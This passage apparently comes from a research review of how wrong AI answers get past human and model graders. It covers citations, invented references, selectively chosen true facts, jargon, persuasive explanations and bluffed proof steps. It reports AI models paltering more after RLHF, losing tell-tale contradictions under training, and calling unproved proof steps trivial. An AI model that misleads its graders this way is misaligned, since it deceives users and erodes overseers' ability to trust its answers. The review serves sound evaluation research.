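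The researchers then examined whether the citations supported the text. For about 780 conversations, they used a model to split the answers into claims, match each claim to the web page cited for it, and label the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The weight was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. The similar weights fit that conclusion, but voters may also have wanted the extra information in answers with more cited claims. When the researchers inspected "irrelevant" citations, they found invented connections, but also loosely related sources and inferences that departed slightly from the page.

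As with LMSYS's analysis of length, the votes can't show whether citations led people to accept wrong answers. Citing more sources also doesn't always win more votes. Models that reasoned before answering generally did better in the votes than similar models that didn't, even though they cited fewer sources.

There is less evidence on statistics. The invented figures in Wen and colleagues' reading task convinced at least one grader, but other features of the arguments changed too. Miroyan and colleagues compared one model with and without web search on a general chat site, with citations hidden. Users preferred the version with search for factual questions, which the researchers attribute partly to its precise figures, dates and names. However, that version did not include such details significantly more often on those questions (53.8% of answers against 41%), and its answers may have been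 more accurate. An experiment on invented statistics would need to add a false number to some answers and an equally long vague phrase, such as "a large amount", to others.

### Model judges and false references

Model judges don't always reward an authoritative reference. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied judges that might check the work of AI assistants in telecoms support and network management, but they used general questions from an earlier study in which Chen and colleagues tested fake references on both people and models.

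Gao and colleagues chose 50 questions with high-scoring answers and had GPT-4o write 11 altered versions of each answer. Each version added one feature, such as extra length, an emotional tone or an appeal to authority. Six models scored the answers from 1 to 10. Three were general-purpose (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and three were smaller and trained specifically to judge.

A false or irrelevant reference lowered the average score GPT-4o gave from 9.12 to 3.94, about the same as its score for answers with a factual error (4.00). Extra length lowered the score only to 8.78. The large penalty for a bad reference is reasonable because an invented reference is itself a false claim.

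The size of the drop is hard to interpret. The researchers say they kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o, acting as the judge, had scored it at least 9, so it is unclear how the same model could then give these answers an average of 3.94. The answers were also meant to be correct apart from the added reference, so the test measures whether a bad reference lowers a correct answer's score, not whether a plausible reference helps a wrong answer pass.

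A judge's response may also depend on whether it can identify the reference as false. A model without web access may detect when an answer misrepresents a famous paper, but it can't look up an obscure one. A stronger test would give judges wrong answers with no reference, a real but irrelevant reference, or an invented one, and let only some judges search the web.

### Invented references that experts missed

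Invented references have appeared in papers that passed expert review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 that the AI-detection company GPTZero found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They appeared in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers the company scanned, or about 1%. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper.

Sakai and colleagues searched 17,842 papers from three series of language technology conferences. Software compared the titles of cited works with databases and flagged possibly invented references in 2,950 papers, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They confirmed at least one non-existent reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The count is a minimum because the software checked only some kinds of reference.

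The results also suggest why reviewers miss invented references. The papers averaged about 42 references, so just confirming that the sources exist would take a reviewer almost an hour and a half at two minutes each. About two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flagged references among many genuine ones. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), reviewers suggested checking a paper's most important citations themselves and leaving the rest to AI, though they were unsure how far to trust its verdicts.

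Courts have found invented citations in lawyers' filings too. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance case because three filings relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge in a New York case ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI-generated citations. The attorneys who filed the citations either didn't check them or missed the false ones, but someone later caught them.

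None of this shows how often people detect invented references. To calculate that for peer review, researchers would need to know how many invented references reviewers caught, including those in papers that conferences rejected. Authors may also have added some references after review. The known court cases include only filings in which someone found the errors. The field cases also don't show that invented references made a paper or filing more convincing, since a reviewer who ignored the reference list would have missed them anyway.

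### Do citations persuade graders or discourage checking?

An invented citation could make an unchecked answer more convincing, or it could make a grader less likely to check the answer at all. Suppose that a grader checks a share k of wrong answers, catches the error whenever they check, and accepts a share a of the wrong answers they don't check. The false positive rate is then:

F = (1 − k) × a

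If citations raise a grader's false positive rate, the rate alone can't show whether they made wrong answers more persuasive or led the grader to check fewer of them. Suppose that without citations, the grader checks and rejects half of the wrong answers and accepts 60% of the rest, for a false positive rate of 30%. The rate rises to 40% if citations lead the grader to accept 80% of the unchecked wrong answers. It also rises to 40% if the grader still accepts 60% of them but checks only a third of the wrong answers.

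Ding and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish them either, because people who saw no citations had nothing to hover over. Li and Aral offer some evidence against reduced checking. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each question and clicked slightly more often. But references also gave them more to read, and the researchers counted all clicks on the page, including those on the rating scale.

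In the experiment with real sources, when wrong answers had sources, people spent longer on them and agreed with them less often. But the averages don't rule out that sources persuaded the people who didn't open them. When wrong answers came with sources but no explanation, people opened a source 27.9% of the time and agreed with the AI 68.2% of the time. If everyone who opened a source rejected the wrong answer, those who didn't open one must have accepted it about 95% of the time, compared with 78.2% for wrong answers without sources. If opening a source made no difference, they accepted it 68.2% of the time.

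In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users checked references more than users of the other chatbots, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. These low rates don't show whether citations add credibility, because the citations may have reassured users or users may never have intended to check them.

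A better experiment would separately vary whether answers have invented citations and whether graders can open links or search the web. It would include both right and wrong answers. Any effect of citations on acceptance among graders who couldn't check would have to come from persuasion. For the other graders, the researchers would record all searches and citation clicks, since a grader can check an answer without using its links. If these graders searched less when an answer had citations, that would be direct evidence that citations discourage checking.

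## How can true statements support a wrong answer?

An answer can also mislead when every sentence is true and every source is real, because the choice or order of facts can lead the reader to a wrong conclusion.

The simplest way to support a wrong answer with true statements is to leave out counter-evidence. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) gives the example of a politician who claims that unemployment is at a 50-year low and that this shows the government's policies are working. The figure is right, but the politician omits that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work and that the figure no longer counts many discouraged workers.

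An accurate quotation can mislead a reader who doesn't know its context. A robot's words about coming "from beyond the stars" suggested to one of Wen and colleagues' graders that the robot was an alien. A comparison can also mislead because of where it starts. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a politician who cut the national debt by 15% after it had risen by 20% in the same term. A debt of 100 would have risen to 120 and then fallen to 102, leaving it higher than at the start of the term.

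True statements can also suggest a false cause. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary mentions the outing first, readers may think it provoked the violence.

Selecting facts can make a wrong conclusion more convincing, and a study that labels answers by looking for false sentences will count a selective answer as correct. Selection changes an answer's content, so it is not a surface feature in the same sense as tone and layout.

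### How far selection can shift the odds

Suppose that ten independent facts bear on whether A or B is right, and that each doubles the odds for the side it supports. Six support A and four support B. Under Bayes' theorem, a reader who starts from even odds multiplies them by the strength of each fact:

All ten facts: 2⁶ / 2⁴ = 4, or 4 to 1 for A

Only the four facts for B: 2⁴ = 16, or 16 to 1 for B

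The full evidence makes A 80% likely, but an advocate who shows only the four facts that support B can leave a naive reader 94% sure of B.

A reader can undo this if they know that ten facts exist and that the advocate shows every fact that helps B. The six missing facts must then support A. If there are n facts and the advocate shows k of them:

odds for B = 2ᵏ / 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2²ᵏ⁻ⁿ

With k = 4 and n = 10, this gives 2⁻², or 4 to 1 for A. The reader reaches the same odds as someone who has seen all ten facts, without learning what the missing ones are.

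The correction fails if the reader is wrong about either point. A reader who thinks there are only six facts gets odds of 4 to 1 for B. If the advocate had room for only four facts, some of the missing ones might also support B, so the reader can conclude only that at least four of the ten do. Doubling the odds here means that each fact has a two-thirds chance of supporting the right side, so the reader should then put the odds at about 2.2 to 1 for B, which is much weaker than 16 to 1 but still favors the wrong answer.

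Real advocates are also less consistent than the one in the example. In Ispano's experiment in *Selective disclosure*, people with an interest in the outcome withheld some evidence that would have helped them. A reader who assumed that all the missing evidence was unfavourable would have overcorrected.

Readers may well correct too little for what an answer leaves out. In a laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* found that senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of omissions. The receivers did not become more suspicious. Someone grading an AI model's answer has even less information, since they rarely know how many relevant facts exist or how the model selected among them.

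### Paltering in negotiations

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying by omission, in which someone passively fails to correct a mistaken belief. For example, suppose a buyer asks whether a car has ever had problems, and it has failed to start twice in the past year. The seller would be paltering if they replied that it started last week in freezing weather.

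In one experiment, 80 students played the owners of land worth much more to a commercial developer than to a residential one. Each asked a buyer, played by a trained assistant, whether the buyer planned commercial development. The buyer always planned to develop the land commercially, but gave one of three kinds of answer. One kind was a palter, a true statement meant to mislead, which began, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

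| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept | Trust in the buyer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 4.67 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 5.05 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 4.82 |

*Sellers' responses before they learned the buyer's real plan, from Rogers and colleagues.*

The palter worked about as well as the lie, and the differences in trust were not significant. Once the sellers learned the truth, their trust fell by 1.85 points after a palter and 2.24 after a lie.

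However, the sellers already knew that the buyer ran a residential development firm, and the experiment didn't include a group that received no answer. The palter may therefore have preserved an existing belief rather than created one. At the least, most sellers didn't treat a reply about the past as a warning that the buyer had avoided a question about the future.

One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she did not help collect the data for this experiment, and the fourth does not know. The three say she did help with a survey in which 52% of 184 executives reported paltering in at least some of their negotiations.

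### True stories about vaccines

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) examines how misleading news affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. It combines experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links. A link's total impact depended on how persuasive it was and how many people saw it.

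Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports a study's main finding, that unflagged content encouraging scepticism about vaccines had 46 times the impact of misinformation flagged by fact-checkers. One Chicago Tribune story reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination and that officials were investigating. According to CIDRAP's news report on the study, more than 50 million Facebook users saw the story, and it had over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined.

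The story's facts don't show that the vaccine caused the death. Suppose one in 100,000 apparently healthy adults dies unexpectedly in any two-week period. If 100 million such people were vaccinated, about 1,000 of them would die within two weeks by coincidence. Readers need a figure like this to interpret a single death. VaccineNation reports that the best predictor of how much a story reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated was how strongly it implied a health risk. Checking whether a story is literally true does not measure what it implies.

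MIT Sloan (2024) notes that the unflagged content was less persuasive than flagged misinformation, so the 46-fold difference came from reach. Because graders read every answer they are assigned, the study doesn't suggest that a selective answer would fool them more often than a false one. Some of the unflagged stories may also have contained errors, since "unflagged" means only that fact-checkers had not marked them as false.

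### Selective answers from AI systems

Researchers have hardly tested whether people who grade AI answers notice selective evidence. In the closest human study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who read AI explanations presenting evidence about a claim seemed fairly alert to evidence that was cherry-picked or taken out of context. But this impression comes from qualitative data, not a measured detection rate, and the paper warns that such evidence may be harder to spot in longer or more complex documents. It also doesn't report how false positive rates differ between selective and balanced answers.

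Liang and colleagues also observed such answers in their shopping experiments, where paltering, as measured by a model judge, rose by 57.8% after RLHF. They also estimated how much different kinds of misleading language reduced the benefit customers got from their purchases. Before training, paltering and unverified claims were about equally harmful, with estimated effects of −0.49 and −0.58. After training, the estimates were −0.89 for paltering and −0.53 for unverified claims.

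These estimates are associations, so they don't prove that the paltering caused the bad purchases. Paltering is also hard to identify. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label misleading language, agreement was only slightly better than chance, although the model judge usually matched the majority.

### Why checking each claim is not enough

A common way to check a long answer is to split it into separate claims and verify each one. In the example with ten facts, this method would confirm all four of the advocate's facts and give the answer a perfect score, because it doesn't check for the six missing facts.

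Checking claims one at a time can miss false connections between true claims. Zheng and colleagues took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, split each into events, and had a model retell the events in a different order that implied different causes. FactScore, which works this way, had an AUC of 0.50 when separating accurate summaries from reordered ones, no better than guessing. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.64 when it judged each summary as a whole.

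These reordered summaries often give a false order of events, because the model was told to present each new event as happening after the previous ones. But a checker can't find that error unless it checks the order, and newer models may do better at this.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sets of truthful posts that suggested a rumour without proving it. Twelve models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he was the first victim. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five copies of a model voted or when another model reviewed their reports and the posts.

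The researchers counted conclusions that the posts didn't support, some of which may have been true. They also tested a monitor that alerts the model when no single post directly supports the claim. The monitor made the models' decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. This kind of monitor suits claims about a single fact, such as a number or a name, but it could wrongly flag a conclusion that properly depends on several posts.

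### What a check for omissions requires

Tang, Wang and Tung built a system called TRACER that looks for important omissions in a claim. It works in five steps:

1. Sort the available evidence into what the claim presents and what it leaves out.
2. State the conclusion that the claim invites.
3. List the assumptions behind that conclusion.
4. Find the assumptions that the conclusion could not survive without, and keep only the omitted facts that bear on them.
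5. Judge the claim again in light of those facts.

One claim was that utility bills were higher under President Obama. This was true, but it suggested that his policies were to blame. The omitted evidence showed that rates had risen faster under President Bush, so TRACER changed the verdict from true to half-true.

The fourth step matters because every answer leaves out most of what could be said. When the researchers removed this step, the system found slightly more half-truths but also raised more false alarms, and its overall performance fell.

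In a test on 2,000 political claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, adding TRACER to one existing fact-checking method raised the share of half-truths detected from 37.9% to 66.8%. The share of "half-true" verdicts that were correct hardly changed (53.7% and 55.3%), so the system was not just calling more claims half-true at random.

This task is easier than grading an AI answer because the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, whose writers had already found the missing facts. The labels also cover more than paltering. The rating scale in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) counts partially accurate statements as "half true", so some of the half-truths may contain false statements.

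Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested how well a system detects half-truths when it has to find the evidence itself. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of half-truths found with the share of "half-true" verdicts that are correct. A single-model version of their system scored 51.1 with all the relevant evidence supplied and 41.5 with 20 passages retrieved by a search. A version in which two models debated the claim scored 61.1 and 56.5 under the same two conditions. Both versions used GPT-4o-mini, so current models may score higher.

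A grader who finds one or two omitted facts may still favour the wrong answer. In the ten-fact example, a grader who finds one of the six missing facts and just adds it to the four already shown gets odds of 8 to 1 for B. The grader would have to find four missing facts to reach even odds, and five to favour A. A grader who treats the first omission as a sign that the answer is one-sided can become suspicious sooner, but has to keep looking to learn which side is right.

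Model judges sometimes overlook counter-evidence they have been given, or leave it out of their verdict. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot test with only two stories, found that models tended to pick out conspicuous grounds for suspicion and miss less prominent facts that cleared a character. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four recent model judges 150 claims that an existing dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer "conflicting" and were instructed not to choose a side in such cases, but they still chose one for 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's labels, but when Xu asked the judges separately whether the evidence was mixed, two of them recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had chosen a side.

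## Do technical language and expert-sounding explanations mislead?

A reader who can't follow a technical passage may take it as a sign of expertise or of bad writing. Psychologists have found both reactions, mostly in experiments on lectures, abstracts and essays written by people.

### A lecture with no content

Armstrong (1980) describes a 1973 study in which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on mathematical game theory in the education of doctors, a subject he knew nothing about. The actor, "Dr. Fox", looked distinguished and had an impressive invented biography, but his talk consisted of meaningless words, false logic, contradictions, irrelevant jokes and references to unrelated topics. The 55 listeners, in three audiences, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They rated the lecture as clear and stimulating, and none realised it was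 nonsense.

The researchers had no comparison group that heard the same actor give a sound lecture, or a dull speaker give the nonsense one. The high ratings could have come from the delivery, the biography, the jargon or politeness. The researchers hypothesized that listeners could "feel satisfied that they have learned" from meaningless content (quoted in Knight, 1977, *The Dr. Fox Effect*), which is different from accepting a particular false claim.

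A later experiment with 207 students, whose abstract appears in Discover, varied both the delivery and the amount of content in lectures. Students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was dull, but not when it was engaging. Engaging delivery seems to have made students less able to tell which lectures had more content, although the ratings may have been too close to the top of the scale to show a difference. Students also scored better on a 26-question test after the engaging lectures, so the higher ratings for those lectures were partly deserved.

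Peer and Babad showed the original video to new audiences in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*. They rejected the earlier interpretation that the lecture had seduced people into believing they had learned something.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) used a more informative design, which Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated how satisfying they found an explanation of it. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining what someone else might know. The bad one merely restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge. Some versions of each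 explanation also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which didn't help explain the mistake.

All groups preferred the good explanations on average. But the 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class rated bad explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when the irrelevant neuroscience was added.

Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people, whose education ranged from no school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings among people with less expertise. In their fitted model, the effect disappeared somewhere between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience. But they found no significant evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones, so they did not confirm that it makes the two harder to tell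 apart. They had planned to recruit 1,000 people, and with the smaller sample they may have missed a modest difference.

Experts weren't clearly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experts gave mere restatements a 2 or 3.

The researchers also collected ratings from 887 students in a classroom, using only the example about knowing facts and a scale from −2 to 2. Without neuroscience, the good explanation averaged 0.83 and the bad one −0.04. With neuroscience, the good explanation averaged 0.28 and the bad one 0.07. The gap shrank from 0.87 to 0.21, but mainly because the neuroscience made the good explanation less satisfying.

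In later experiments by Weisberg and colleagues, summarised in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people who had to choose between two explanations generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. This suggests that neuroscience makes any explanation more convincing, an effect that cancels out when both explanations contain it. Any reference to the brain had this effect, with or without jargon, so the cause may be the prestige of brain science rather than technical vocabulary.

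Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, that found the effect on laypeople to be mild. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) tested whether other sciences have a similar effect, for example when an explanation of a biological phenomenon includes irrelevant chemistry jargon. They found no such effect in three preregistered experiments, and suggest that it may be weaker than researchers thought or may be changing over time.

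The evidence that brain images make explanations more convincing is weaker than the evidence that irrelevant neuroscience text does. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several failures to replicate an early finding that brain images make scientific reasoning more convincing. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, tested text and pictures in experiments with 385 students. The irrelevant text made explanations more appealing, but adding a picture made no difference.

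### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research described in two abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence with a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to one abstract, chosen at random. The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned anything its symbols could stand for.

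| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |

*Ratings ran from 0 to 100. From Eriksson.*

The overall advantage was 4.7 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was no smaller among people who had read more than 100 research reports, so reading research did not protect them. Mathematical training might have protected people, but they choose their own field, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result. The group with scientific degrees was also small, so a true advantage of up to about 3 points in that group remains plausible.

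Both abstracts came from well-regarded papers, so the experiment shows that an equation can make research look better, but not that it can hide a flaw.

### Needlessly long words

Long words can make readers judge a text less favourably. In the first of five experiments in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) took extracts from applicants' personal statements and replaced either a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Seventy-one Stanford students decided whether to admit the applicants, on a scale from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance). The average rating was 0.67 for the original extracts, −0.17 for those with a third of these words replaced, and −2.1 for those with all of them replaced.

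A thesaurus can make any text awkward, so Oppenheimer also tried the reverse, replacing long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. Students rated its author as more intelligent when they read the simplified version (4.80 against 4.26 out of 7). A simpler translation of a passage by Descartes also earned its author a higher rating.

Hard-to-read text seems to be part of the reason, because a difficult font also lowered ratings. But when the print was faint because the printer was obviously low on toner, students rated the author higher than usual, perhaps because they overcorrected for the difficulty.

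The individual results are fragile. The main test statistics for the personal statements and the Descartes translations give p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06, though the paper reports both as below 0.05. The students also judged authors and applicants rather than whether a claim was true. Oppenheimer adds that the students were educated and motivated enough to understand the long words, and that people who know less about a subject might react differently.

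### When jargon should help

These results are compatible if technical language has opposing effects. Suppose that it makes a text harder to read, which costs it f rating points. With probability u, the reader sees that the technical material is empty or wrong and deducts another v points. Otherwise, the reader takes it as a sign of expertise and adds g points. The average change in the rating is:

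Δ = (1 − u)g − uv − f

Jargon therefore helps if u is less than (g − f) / (g + v). With g = 10, v = 10 and f = 2, it helps as long as the reader sees through it less than 40% of the time.

A short, irrelevant remark about the frontal lobe should make an explanation more convincing to novices, because it is easy to read and they rarely notice that it is irrelevant. A meaningless equation should be less persuasive to readers with mathematical training, who are more likely to recognize that it is meaningless. Replacing a short word with a long synonym doesn't suggest any extra knowledge, so it adds almost no credibility and the reader notices only that the text is harder to read.

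The formula also suggests what happens to discriminability. If a right answer uses its technical terms properly, there is nothing to see through, and its rating changes by g − f. The gap between right and wrong answers then grows by:

(g − f) − Δ = u(g + v)

If a reader never sees through jargon, it makes right and wrong answers more acceptable by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. For an expert, jargon widens the gap, because the expert notices misused terms in wrong answers. Jargon makes errors harder to detect only if it also hides a fault that the reader would have noticed in plain words. Weisberg and colleagues' original result suggests that this can happen, since the neuroscience may have distracted novices from how empty the bad explanations were, but the larger replication did not confirm it.

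### AI explanations that people use to check claims

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied explanations from GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty crowdworkers, split into five groups of 16 that received different kinds of help, each judged the truth of 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements meant to fool others. The model based its explanations on ten passages from Wikipedia, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

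| Help | Accuracy when the model's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

*From Si and colleagues. The groups without the explanation judged the same claims.*

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages, and they took 1 minute per claim with explanations instead of 2.5 with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. They often said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Others said they trusted the model because they knew nothing about the topic.

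Since each claim is either true or false, 35% accuracy means that people accepted 65% of the model's wrong verdicts. They accepted 87% of its right ones, so their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was about 0.7. People without help reached the model's verdict on 51% of the claims it got wrong and 61% of those it got right, a d′ of about 0.3. The explanations therefore made people much more likely to agree with the model, but no worse at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. With the passages, d′ was about 0.9 and agreement rose less. These figures are rough because the groups were small.

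Whether explanations help overall depends on how often the model is right. If the accuracy rates in the table stayed the same, the model would have to be right more than about 70% of the time for people to do better with explanations than with passages. Current models are right more often than GPT-3.5, but this doesn't mean people are better at catching the errors that remain.

People most often overruled a wrong explanation because it contradicted itself (41% of cases). One explanation rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. A model that writes more coherent explanations would give readers fewer such clues. Wen and colleagues saw these contradictions disappear from arguments during RLHF.

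Every explanation included a verdict, and no group saw the verdict alone. So the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the explanation and how much from the verdict.

### Plausible explanations and model judges

The October 2026 experiment by Cai and colleagues avoids this problem because its 14 model judges always saw the answer, with or without an explanation. Its main test used 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, with 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones. The judges had no reference answers.

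Three kinds of text supported the answer: a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning, and a deliberately persuasive argument. The two controls were vague text that could accompany any answer and reasoning taken from a different question.

| Text beside the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% | – | – |
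| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | +0.04 | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% | +0.09 | −0.45 |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | +0.06 | −0.39 |
| Vague text | 74.9% | 54.5% | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Reasoning from another question | 46.0% | 25.5% | +0.05 | +0.95 |

*Averages for 14 judges, from Cai and colleagues, with their rejection rates converted to acceptance rates.*

Supporting explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Twelve of the 14 judges became more willing to accept answers, as measured by the threshold c, while the judges' average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) didn't clearly change. For plain justifications, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a small loss is still possible. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so measuring accuracy alone would have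 missed the rise of about 13 points in the share of wrong answers the judges accepted.

The shift also affected confident verdicts. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" after seeing it without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a supporting explanation, but only 10% with vague text.

The vague text is the part of the experiment most like Dr. Fox's lecture. It refers to "key visual elements" and "contextual clues" without describing anything in the image, and it scores as much harder to read than the real explanations on a standard readability formula. It made the judges slightly stricter, which suggests that impressive generalities are not enough to persuade them. But the text never mentions the answer, and its closing claim of only "moderate confidence" may work as a hedge.

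Judges who knew the subject could still be misled. In a separate test with 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. The effect varied between judges. In the main test, the content of the explanations hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

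Cai and colleagues did not vary technical vocabulary separately from how well an explanation supported its answer. Their medical questions provide indirect evidence, because explanations there probably use more technical terms. Plain justifications raised acceptance of wrong answers by 9.4 points on those questions, compared with 20.9 points on questions chosen because models tend to describe things that aren't in the image. The effect was therefore not unusually large for technical subject matter.

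### What carries over to AI answers

Experiments by Si and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues directly show that people and model judges accept more wrong AI answers when a plausible explanation supports them. The evidence on difficult wording is more limited. When Hosking and colleagues asked models for complex language, crowdworkers marked about as many answers as factually wrong as when the models had no style instruction.

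The experiments on Dr. Fox, irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless equations used material that people had written or performed, and they measured satisfaction or perceived quality, not whether people judged the material correct, so applying their results to AI answers is extrapolation. An AI answer has no distinguished speaker behind it, which could make jargon less persuasive. But a language model can support a wrong answer with technical detail that is relevant to the question, which may mislead a non-specialist more than a meaningless equation would.

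To test this, specialists could write plain and technical versions of the same right and wrong AI answers without changing any claims. Graders from inside and outside the field would judge whether each answer was correct.

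## How do wrong mathematical proofs get past graders?

A proof establishes its conclusion only if every step follows from what came before, so a single invalid step voids it. A well-known false proof that 2 = 1 takes two equal numbers, a and b, neither of them zero:

1. a = b
2. a² = ab
3. a² − b² = ab − b²
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
5. a + b = b
6. 2b = b, so 2 = 1

Only line 5 is invalid. It divides both sides by a − b, which is zero.

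When a proof reaches an absurd conclusion, the reader knows something is wrong. Graders usually get no such warning, because competition problems often ask for a proof of a true statement. They can then tell that a proof fails only by checking its steps.

### What a bluffed step looks like

A bluffed step is a step the writer calls obvious, known or proved without a valid justification. *Proof or Bluff* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) collects examples from AI models' answers to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-based competition for high-school students.

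In the simplest case, a proof uses a word such as "trivially" or "clearly" in place of an argument. "Clearly, a continuous curve has a tangent somewhere" sounds safe but is false, since some continuous curves are jagged at every point. OpenAI's o3-mini often called essential steps trivial. Other phrases can also replace an argument. In one problem, Claude 3.7 needed a choice of roots for which none of a polynomial's coefficients was zero. It considered the case where two choices make the same coefficient zero, wrote "Continuing this logic", and concluded that a suitable choice always exists. It never addressed the case where the two choices make different coefficients zero.

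A model may also treat a pattern in a few cases as proof of a general rule. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 41². On the same polynomial problem, Google's Flash-Thinking worked through a polynomial with the roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, then declared the result proved for all polynomials. Its example worked because all the roots were positive, but the roots 1 and −1 give x² − 1, where the coefficient of x is zero.

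An unstated assumption is harder to spot because graders have no sentence to check. In one geometry problem, o3-mini had to prove that a point C is the midpoint of a segment whose ends lie on a circle. The model assumed, without stating it, that C is outside the circle. The midpoint of such a segment is always inside, so the assumption contradicts the statement the model was trying to prove.

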